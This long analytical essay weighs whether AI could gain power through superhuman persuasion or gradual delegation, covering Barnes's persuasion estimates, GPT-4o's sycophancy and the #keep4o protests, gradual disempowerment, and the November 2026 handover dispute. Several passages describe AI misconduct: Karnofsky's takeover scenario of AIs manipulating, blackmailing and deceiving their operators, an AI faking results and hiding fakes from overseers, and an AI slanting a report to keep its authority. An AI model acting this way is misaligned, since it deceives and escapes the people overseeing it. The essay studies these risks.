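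Critics also argued in 2022 that long-term skill could grow out of short-term training. A model that learns to predict the next word of a text also learns something about how wars and product launches tend to go. Much of long-term planning consists of short pieces of reasoning, such as noticing that a plan has failed and choosing what to do next. The progress of AI agents supports this argument, at least for software.

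Long-term goals might develop in a similar way. Barak and Edelman thought this unlikely if each task earned a separate reward. One critic imagined a company that rewards an AI for code that gets good results, so the AI learns to fake the results. Months later, the company discovers some of the fakes and trains the AI not to produce them. The AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid only the fakes that somebody would eventually discover. In the second case, it has to think months ahead about what its overseers will notice, which is a form of social cunning.

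However, METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, while Barak and Edelman were concerned with how long it takes to find out whether a strategy has worked. A week of programming that ends in an automatic test is short-term by their definition. They predicted that AI would be very good at such work, and that prediction has held up well.

Models still do worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. An AI can rerun a program that fails, but it cannot reset a committee after a bad pitch and try again.

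These results suggest that judgment is harder to train than programming. Because the models had not reached even human-level judgment, the results are not evidence that better judgment than ours would be useless. The argument about prediction horizons still holds, since it never depended on how well reinforcement learning would work. It shows that some long-range plans are too hard for any person or AI, but not that nothing could be better at strategy than humans are.

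### The dog and the bone

Barak and Edelman say very little about social manipulation itself, but they doubt that greater intelligence helps much with it. They cite the difficulty of persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy.

One critic replied that a rock is even harder to persuade than a dog, though we are much smarter than rocks. A listener has to be complex enough to be persuaded. Adult humans, unlike dogs, can follow an argument and weigh a distant promise, and they will give up things they value for a pension or a place in heaven.

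People have more power over dogs than the example of the bone implies. They can distract a dog or offer it something better than the bone, and with years of training they can get dogs to herd sheep. They also decide where dogs live, what they eat and whether they breed. If AI systems had that kind of power over us, being able to refuse them sometimes would be little comfort.

The remark also fits badly with Barak and Edelman's own expectation that AI will surpass humans at marketing. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) describes experiments in which AI systems were already more persuasive than human experts in text conversations.

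Adam Elkus gives better examples of human obstinacy in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of friction, in which information proves false, machines break down, and people don't do what the planner expects. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a small circle of advisers and depended on informants and officers who told their superiors what they wanted to hear. An AI working through human agents would depend on similar reports. People also cheat machines, as when Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trick the companies' software into raising fares. Elkus imagines an AI that sets out to manipulate humanity and is cheated by hucksters looking for quick money.

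Friction would make an AI's campaign take more time and resources, but the AI's opponents would face friction too. Social skill can also reduce some of it. A ruler better than Putin at noticing when subordinates were lying would have had a more accurate picture of Ukraine. Elkus says his objections don't decisively refute the scenarios he criticises.

### Whether matching the best humans would be enough

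The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could take over a country even if skill at influencing people levels off just above the best humans, because Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte did it with human brains. An AI could do the same through human proxies, people who act for it, knowingly or not. It could help many ambitious people at once, then concentrate on those who were making progress. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, so an AI with such a ruler as its proxy could get what it needed to manage without humans.

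The essay replies to a friend who believed there is mostly "an efficient market for power". In an efficient stock market, obvious bargains don't last, because traders buy them. Similarly, if there were an easy way to seize power, somebody would already have tried it and others would have learned to resist. The essay argues that this market can stop being efficient in a crisis. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could wait for a crisis too.

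These examples are all people who succeeded, though, and nobody knows how many equally gifted schemers failed. The essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail, and relies on the number of proxies to make up for it. But would-be dictators compete with one another, and any of them might reveal who was helping. The winner might also stop listening. Germany helped Lenin return to Russia in 1917 but did not run the country afterwards. A simpler plan in the essay is to win over the head of an AI company, who probably thinks well of AI already and whose products reach an enormous number of people.

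One sceptical reader suspected that humans are already close to the limit of persuasive skill, because persuading others has long helped people to have children, while proving theorems has not. Humphrey's evolutionary ratchet would also have pushed humans towards that limit. Even an AI at that limit would have an advantage over Lenin, because a company could run as many copies of it as its computers allow.

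The AI's opponents could run copies too, so Barak and Edelman's point about humans with AI help is harder to answer than their dog example. In the discussion of their essay, one of the two wrote that an AI no better than humans at long-term planning would be just another power-seeker in a world that already has them. This is reassuring only if the AI systems on the human side are loyal and about as capable as the one they oppose. A critic warned that if most advanced systems had goals that conflicted with ours, the defending systems might join the attack. People would also have to use the help they had, and a committee member who hears a good pitch over lunch may see no reason to ask an AI for a second opinion.

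## The view that persuasion could become superhuman first

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. He gave no reasons and defined neither term. A week later, Lee (2023) collected reactions in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. One commentator dismissed the idea, and another thought some AI was already that persuasive.

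Barak and Edelman doubted that extra intelligence would help much in dealing with stubborn people. Altman's forecast, by contrast, implies that influencing people is one of the easier things for a machine to learn. If he is right, AI systems could for a time be able to talk people into almost anything but still need humans to run laboratories and plan campaigns.

### Persuasion without a plan

Daniel Kokotajlo, then working with the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, had made a fuller argument in 2020. He described "persuasion tools", software that helps its owner change other people's minds. Some would work out which messages persuade which audiences, some choose what appears in a news feed, and some chat with people directly. A "coach" would read your past conversations with someone and suggest what to say next.

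Most of these tools already existed in weak form, and Kokotajlo thought they could improve a great deal before AI matched humans at everything. Some arguments work only on certain people, and only after a lot of refinement. No salesperson has enough conversations to discover them, but a company with records of millions might. He expected gradual progress and better defences too, but he thought even a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

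None of this requires an AI with goals. Suppose a political party tunes a chatbot to strengthen its members' convictions. The members enjoy talking to it, become more devoted, recruit their friends and pay for a better version. The party's human strategists do all the planning. Kokotajlo feared that such tools would leave the world with fewer and more dogmatic ideologies, and so make it worse at noticing dangers and cooperating against them. He gave a 5% chance that this problem was more important than the usual one of giving AI systems the right goals.

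A critic replied that what matters is how good people are at persuasion compared with the other skills that shape the future. By that reasoning, better persuasion is most worrying when it comes before improvements in those other skills, as Altman forecast it would.

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, gave the definitions that Altman's post lacks. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, she described three kinds of persuasive AI. She estimated the chance that each would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Her estimates assumed that someone would spend about $100 million on developing that kind of AI, in addition to general progress in the field.

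| Kind of AI | Its effect on about half of the people who use it | Chance of arriving first |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They know it may be lying, but after talking to it they trust it above other sources for at least a few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it sways their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
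| Assistant | They take its advice over their friends' and let it filter their news | 30% |

Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". They show that she considered each outcome less likely than not, so Altman's forecast is bolder than hers.

She thought persuasion might come first mainly because a conversation takes minutes or hours, while a strategy takes months or years. A model could begin by imitating skilled human persuaders and then improve through practice. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions.

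Barnes also saw reasons for doubt. Our ancestors had to resist manipulation as well as practise it, so there should be few easy tricks left to find. Political campaigns also seem to change few votes. But a canvasser gets a few minutes with each voter, while an AI companion might get hours every day, so she thought its influence might be closer to a spouse's than to a canvasser's.

### How a model learns to please and how it learns to prove

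Language models first learn from text that includes sermons, sales talk, love letters and political arguments, so they have many examples of people persuading one another. Companies then shape the models' behavior through post-training, which they base partly on human approval.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one training step. The trainers give the model a prompt, score its responses, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In a common method, they compare each score with the average and make a larger adjustment when the difference is larger.

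A woman might tell a chatbot that she is about to spend her savings on opening a café. One response calls her brave, and 90% of users would give it a thumbs-up. Another asks how long she could survive without a profit, and only 50% would approve. The average is 70%, so the first response scores 20 percentage points above average and the second 20 below. The training step makes the model more likely to praise and less likely to ask about money, although nobody decided it should flatter people.

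OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated its GPT-4o model using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra source of reward. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it, then began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI believes that several changes, including the use of these ratings, combined to cause the problem.

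Training on approval can therefore make a model more ingratiating than its makers want. But pleasing people is only part of persuading them, and sometimes the two conflict. To get the chair of the hospital committee to abandon his plan for the money, for example, a model may have to criticize the plan when praising it would please him more. Flattery may still earn trust that makes a later request more likely to succeed.

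Mathematics provides a much cleaner signal than the café owner's thumbs-up, which comes from somebody who doesn't know whether the café will fail. Suppose a model writes four attempts at a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The checker rejects three attempts, which score 0, and accepts the fourth, which scores 1. The average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards the successful attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each failure with a weight of 0.25. Charming prose doesn't affect the score. The trainers can repeat this step millions of times, and the same checker works for harder theorems.

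Attempts to influence an institution give an even worse training signal. The hospital committee decides late, and an AI that loses the vote can't tell whether its third paragraph annoyed somebody or the chair had already promised the money elsewhere. Trainers could average out such accidents over a thousand committees, but only if a thousand hospitals agreed to take part.

Barnes's paid chats would avoid the delay, but she recognised that what people say right after a conversation is a poor guide to what they believe or will do later. She suggested follow-up surveys and studying how people's use of a product changes over time. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users is well placed to track those changes in use.

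The case that persuasion could become superhuman first is strongest for short conversations, where feedback is easy to collect. It is weaker for persuading a committee, where an AI would have to combine persuasion with planning. Reinforcement learning on proofs and programs might help with the planning, but it doesn't give the AI practice at persuading people who have reasons to resist.

### The GPT-4o protests

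An AI system can sometimes affect an institution just by being liked. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, who began protesting within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, from someone GPT-4o had helped through anxiety and depression. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that a student told Sam Altman the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others complained that OpenAI had taken away a tool they used for work.

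That Sunday Altman announced that GPT-4o would return and called its sudden removal a mistake. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In January 2026, OpenAI wrote that the complaints had influenced the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, 2026). It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure probably understates demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own versions before the deadline.

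*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests as grief at losing something people were attached to, not as a rational judgment about lost capability. The protesters' posts suggest a mixture of the two. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Users also resented having no choice, which Lai concludes helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they cannot show how ordinary users felt.

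*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger set of posts from the movement. It classified 8,548 of them, or 15%, as mainly about experiences with GPT-4o, and 8,787 as mainly about OpenAI's response and whether people could trust the company. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English comments, also quotes one user who cried all morning and another who just found the new model worse at reasoning.

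These accounts contain no evidence that GPT-4o planned the protests or asked anyone to campaign for it. Customers have also rescued products that have no social ability. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its recipe, and angry drinkers made the company bring back the old one within three months. But a chatbot, unlike a soft drink, can talk with people about their personal problems. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself.

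Barnes had imagined something similar in a pessimistic scenario, where companies facing regulation would make people feel sorry for AI companions that were supposedly afraid of being modified or shut down. In 2025, users instead put pressure on the company that made the model. Their protests kept the model in ChatGPT for about six more months and gave it some influence over its successors, a real effect on a powerful company. But OpenAI still had the final decision, and the protesters were asking for something they already wanted. We can't tell from this case whether a model could use such attachment to get people to do something they would otherwise refuse.

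Two months after the protests, Altman described a danger that requires no intention in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He imagined most of the world talking to a single model that keeps learning from those conversations. The model might gradually convince everybody of something, and so "accidentally take over the world". His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade.

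Cowen's experience is good evidence against sudden mass conversions. It is weaker evidence against Altman's scenario, in which a tiny push in the same direction, repeated across hundreds of millions of people, could be enough. Almost nobody would notice a push that small, so Altman's worry is hard to confirm or dismiss.

### The forecast in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

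Persuasion has no comparable achievement. The nearest is a result from 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) found that AI systems changed people's views more than champion debaters did, but not when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. One of the models tested was GPT-4o, released in 2024. If beating experts in a text conversation counts as superhuman persuasion, AI reached it early, and there is a good case that Altman was right.

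That standard is generous because participants in such experiments have agreed to listen. Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects outside the laboratory in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and found very little. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those it targeted replied.

Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising but did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, since many things affect an election and the party might have done even worse without the adverts. Unlike a chatbot, an AI-generated advert also can't answer a voter's objections.

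Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, sets a higher standard. A superhuman AI would have to be clearly better in several important respects than the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy or Bill Clinton at talking politics in person. Linch counts building relationships, holding attention and shaping what whole groups believe as part of persuasion, and places current AI between the median person and the median professional, based more on AI's apparent lack of impact in the world than on experiments. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch still thinks AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best humans in the near future.

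Settling a conflict that generations of diplomats had failed to resolve might be a persuasive feat on the scale of proving the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could confirm the success right away, because the peace agreement might collapse a year later. A smaller but more practical test would give an AI and the best human persuaders the same access to people who would rather not listen. The AI would have to persuade them to make a sacrifice more often than the humans did, and the people it persuaded would have to stand by their decision months later.

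Successful manipulation might also stay hidden, whereas mathematicians announce their proofs. The lack of visible cases is therefore only moderate evidence that AI is incapable of superhuman persuasion. It is stronger evidence that such persuasion is not yet cheap and widely available, because political campaigns and foreign propagandists would have strong reasons to use it.

So far the clearest superhuman results have come in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Taken literally, Altman's forecast is still open, because he compared persuasion with general intelligence, not with mathematics, and AI systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis still do worse than people at some work that calls for judgment. But he said persuasion would become superhuman "well before" general intelligence, and the faster AI improves at everything else, the less time remains for persuasion to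 get that far ahead.

Barnes's estimates are also hard to score. Some people have clearly bonded with a chatbot or come to rely on one for advice, but her definitions require about half of users to do so. The planning she had in mind covers months of work across different fields, such as doing most of a chief executive's job. In METR's tests, recent models can handle tasks about a working week long, mostly in software, so it isn't yet settled which of her two abilities will come first.

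## The view that influence depends on what people hand over

An AI might gain control of a hospital's budget just by doing its job, without winning over anyone on the budget committee. Suppose the hospital first uses it to check invoices. It makes fewer mistakes than the accountants, so the next year the committee asks it to draft the budget. The members rewrite a third of the first draft, a few lines of the second and none of the fourth. They still vote on the budget every year, but the AI now decides where the money goes.

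On this view, influence comes mainly from access, authority and trust, which institutions give to whatever does the work well and cheaply. An AI therefore needs neither great cunning nor superhuman planning to gain influence. Some people who accept this expect us to hand over so much that we lose control of our own institutions, while others think we can choose how much to hand over.

### Why institutions respond to people

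*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the pessimistic case. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on them. Voting and consumer choice also help, but this dependence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could do without its people.

You can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and you can pay for it because someone pays you for your work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and workers receive about 60% of output as pay. If AI does the work more cheaply, employers will stop paying people to do it, and companies will have less reason to make what those people want.

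This could happen while most people were getting richer. Suppose an economy's output grows from 100 to 500 while the workers' share falls from 60% to 15%. Their income rises from 60 to 75, but they no longer receive most of the money. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a few years of good wages would not rule out a later collapse.

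Somebody would presumably own the AI systems, and the economy would still respond to the owners. That would be extreme inequality, not humanity as a whole losing control. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI labour would be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee closely. This is one of the less certain steps in their argument, because an owner can notice that profits have stopped without following every trade.

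Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and one that wants willing soldiers may have to grant them rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems generated the revenue, ran the offices and operated the weapons, governments would have less reason to care what citizens thought.

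Oil states provide some evidence for this view. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can become less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive when a state no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, at least if it still needs its people in other ways.

Ideas have also depended on people, since a belief spreads only if people repeat it. A belief that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence has limited how harmful a culture can become. If AI systems wrote the songs and sermons, passed them on and made up much of the audience, an ideology could flourish without benefiting its human followers.

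Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became part of later models' training data, and a model from Meta would adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, though, and its spread depended on people finding it entertaining.

Governments could try to offset the economic harm, for example by taxing AI companies and supporting people who had lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens who once paid for the government would then depend on its payments, which would give it leverage over them. Companies can also use their profits to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

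People as a whole can lose influence even if no AI plots against them and each one follows its instructions exactly. A company may use AI to cut costs, a ministry may use it to clear a backlog, and a lonely person may turn to it for a patient listener.

### A very large number of ordinary AIs

Holden Karnofsky considered a more hostile case in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed that AI systems would for some reason work together to overthrow humanity, and argued that roughly human ability could be enough for them to succeed because there would be so many of them.

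Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power used for training could later run many copies for a year. Karnofsky estimated the number of copies at several hundred million, using figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assuming that the first AI able to do a remote worker's job arrives around 2036. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than a thousand times the staff of Google. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, so their number might soon reach billions.

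An AI that thinks for hours about each task needs more computing power per copy, which increases c and reduces the estimated number of copies. Several hundred million copies of one system would share its blind spots, so they might achieve less than the same number of different people.

Karnofsky expects humans to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. Companies would put AIs in charge of important decisions and perhaps of robots and weapons. He therefore agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about how AIs would gain so much power, but his scenario also requires the AIs to share an aim.

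We can't tell from numbers alone whether AI systems would turn against people. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discussed future AIs that vastly outnumber humans. A main question was how well such AIs would treat us, and whether it matters that current ones mostly seem nice.

### Capability without power

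The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think AI's influence depends on what people let it do, but they find this reassuring. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

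On this view, an AI's capability is distinct from its power. A hospital's AI may be the best budget planner in the world, but if it can only make suggestions and a person has to approve every payment, it can't move any money. If the hospital replaced it with a much more capable model and kept the same rules, the new model would have no more authority than the old one. The title of Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), sums up the idea.

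Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because researchers have to invent methods, companies have to turn them into products, and institutions have to adopt the products and reorganise around them. AI's successes in mathematics don't refute this forecast, because AI can produce a correct proof without institutions such as hospitals changing how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which people and organisations stay in control, and controlling AI takes up a growing part of people's jobs.

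The essay *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* takes Narayanan to expect that AI will make most of the decisions that Tim Cook made as head of Apple, though its author worries about misreading him. If that reading is right, Narayanan and Kulveit could both picture a chief executive who leaves most decisions to AI, but they would disagree about whether that person was still in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues can answer that limiting what an AI may do puts an organization at a competitive disadvantage. If one hospital insists on approving every payment and another lets its AI pay suppliers immediately, the second may get better prices. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist such pressure to lose out eventually to people who don't. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they need not resemble those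 of earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that carelessness is a competitive disadvantage too. If an AI sends a million pounds to a fake supplier, the hospital will want the approvals back, and its insurer may demand them. Slow adoption would also give legislators time to impose the same limits on every hospital, so cautious ones wouldn't lose out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual disempowerment argument, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), argue that even an AI with general human-level intelligence would not make a truly post-human bureaucracy possible.

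The argument from carelessness works best when mistakes show up quickly and clearly. A fake supplier turns up in the accounts within weeks. If the AI instead spends slightly too little on mental health for ten years, patients will suffer, but the committee may never learn that underspending was the cause. It might conclude from the lack of scandals that it can safely stop checking.

### How much people have delegated so far

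AI companies have handed much of their own work to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026. OpenAI says its agents do 3.1 days of work for every day a human does, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026).

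These figures measure work rather than authority. An engineer who decides what to build and rejects bad code can remain in control while typing almost nothing. But at OpenAI's ratio, someone who spent an eight-hour day checking the agents would have to review about 25 hours of work. According to the same report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that reading the models' written reasoning, a safety method the company relies on heavily, is becoming less reliable.

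Outside the AI companies, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this shift, but Kulveit and colleagues would also expect it, as a stage before supervision becomes nominal. To distinguish between the two accounts, we would need to know how often supervisors overrule the AI and whether they could still do the job without it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised.

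In September 2025 Albania gave an AI system at least the appearance of authority when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named a system called Diella as a minister. He said it would gradually take over decisions about public contracts. Rama remained responsible for Diella, so the appointment is better evidence of enthusiasm for delegation than of a transfer of power. He presented it as a way to fight corruption, which suggests that an AI can gain authority because people distrust the officials it would replace.

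Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that people who consider a handover to AI inevitable have overestimated how quickly AI would displace humans. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that if these people had heard five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness and loss of human influence than we now see. He conceded that he could prove wrong if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones. His observation counts against a fast version of the disempowerment argument, but less against Kulveit and colleagues' version, in which wages hold up until late in the process.

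### The dispute of November 2026

Much of the argument so far assumes that people would lose control by accident. In late November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should give up some control on purpose. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

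Supporters of handing decisions to AI compare it to self-driving cars. They say people should drive much less once statistics show that these cars are safer than human drivers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that we would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

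Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

On the day Axios published its report, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control to position themselves commercially and politically without changing what they build. He said the reporting had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, which also included Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude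 not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei's distinction makes sense for a car. The passenger chooses the destination and everyone agrees that crashes are bad, so we can learn a lot about who should drive by counting crashes. But members of a hospital committee deciding whether to buy a scanner or hire nurses may disagree about the goal itself, and they can't use accident statistics to settle that.

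But an AI can also come to govern by taking on enough separate tasks. If it forecasts demand, ranks requests and drafts the budget, all from beginning to end, it has done most of the governing. Amodei's line would therefore not prevent the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Neither would Wang's or Altman's statements, since their companies sell systems that do such tasks.

On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026) quotes its two principles: the limits should be "evolving", and developers should show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, because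 a developer that had to prove its safeguards might have to stop, though whether it did would depend largely on who decides what is sufficient.

The public statements were less gloomy than some private ones. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone building AI at a large company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule over everyone. He didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence existed. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay Ball adapted from his lecture, is named for the belief that such an outcome is inevitable. Nobody in these accounts says that an AI persuaded them of this. If influential people expect to hand over control anyway, an AI may not have to do much persuading to get it.

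### Whether cunning decides who gets authority and who keeps it

The main objection is that an AI could use social skill to make people willing to hand over authority. Institutions give work to whatever seems to do it well. A bad translation or a crashed program is easy to spot, but a hospital committee can't rerun the year with a different budget to find out whether the AI's budget was any good. It has to judge partly by how clear, confident and trustworthy the AI appears. If two systems plan equally well, the committee will probably choose the one that makes its members feel listened to.

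Karnofsky's argument also relies on social skill more than its emphasis on numbers suggests. His AIs need computers that people can't shut down. He imagines them getting these by recruiting human allies through manipulation, blackmail or genuine promises of good treatment later, or by deceiving the company that runs them into thinking they are hard at work. An AI of average human ability could do some of this, as human fraudsters do. But every attempt risks exposure, and less skilled AIs would presumably attract the authorities' attention sooner.

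Social skill could matter again when people want their authority back. Suppose two committee members become uneasy and propose drafting next year's budget themselves. The committee asks for a report on the costs and risks of doing so, and the AI writes it. The AI could defend its position without lying, by describing every risk of the change and few of the risks of carrying on. This takes much less cunning than winning over strangers, because the committee already trusts the AI and relies on it for information.

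In some cases cunning would hardly matter. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that AI will soon take over. If the hospital has let its accountants go and nobody has drafted a budget for eight years, it may be unable to take the work back, even from an AI with no charm. Many offices already keep software that everyone hates, because replacing it would be too disruptive. An AI's social skill would make the most difference earlier, while the accountants still work there and the committee is undecided.

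## What tests on humans show about social ability and general intelligence

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that people have a "social intelligence", an ability to understand and manage others that differs from skill with ideas or machines. But according to *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability*, he thought social skills, and even virtues, would tend to accompany cognitive ability.

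Psychologists soon built a test of social intelligence, with questions about how to act in awkward situations and what state of mind lay behind a remark. In 1937 Thorndike's son Robert and Saul Stein reviewed such attempts and concluded that the best-known test largely measured skill with words. A charming person who read slowly could do badly on it. Interest revived after 1990, when Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced the idea of emotional intelligence. They later helped write tests of it with right and wrong answers.

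### Emotional intelligence and the g factor

*Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) analysed the scores of 688 college and community college students on 21 measures. Fifteen covered five conventional abilities, such as reasoning with numbers and processing visual information. The other six covered perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, with two measures for each.

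The researchers then compared statistical models of how the scores might be related. In the simplest model, a single ability explains the scores on all 21 measures. Another has five conventional and three emotional abilities that correlate freely, with no g. A hierarchical model puts g at the top and broad abilities, including emotional intelligence, below it. In a bifactor model, g and a narrower ability both directly influence the score on each measure.

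The model with eight correlated abilities and the hierarchical model both fitted adequately. In the hierarchical model, emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.80 on g, so g accounted for 64% of the differences among people in emotional intelligence. The single-ability model did not fit well enough, which suggests that the six emotional tests measure something besides g. But the data don't prove that g exists, because the eight-ability model fitted without it.

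MacCann and colleagues used only one test of emotional intelligence, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), so a quirk of that test might have produced their result. *A conceptual replication of emotional intelligence as a second-stratum factor of intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) repeated the analysis with different tests, which 830 people took online. Participants looked at ten photographs of eyes and chose the emotion each person was feeling, then answered questions about emotions in short written situations. The researchers measured general ability with verbal reasoning questions and puzzles about series of letters and numbers. Emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.70 on g, close to the 0.74 for the series puzzles.

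The hierarchical model behind the 0.70 at first produced an impossible value, so Evans and colleagues set to zero the part of verbal reasoning that g did not explain. This made g effectively the same as verbal reasoning in their model, which is close to the problem that Robert Thorndike and Stein found in 1937. The emotional tests also correlated more with the verbal questions (0.39 to 0.50) than with the series puzzles (0.28 to 0.35). Reading skill can't fully explain this, because the test with photographs of eyes required little reading and still correlated with verbal reasoning at 0.39, though choosing between words for emotions takes some vocabulary.

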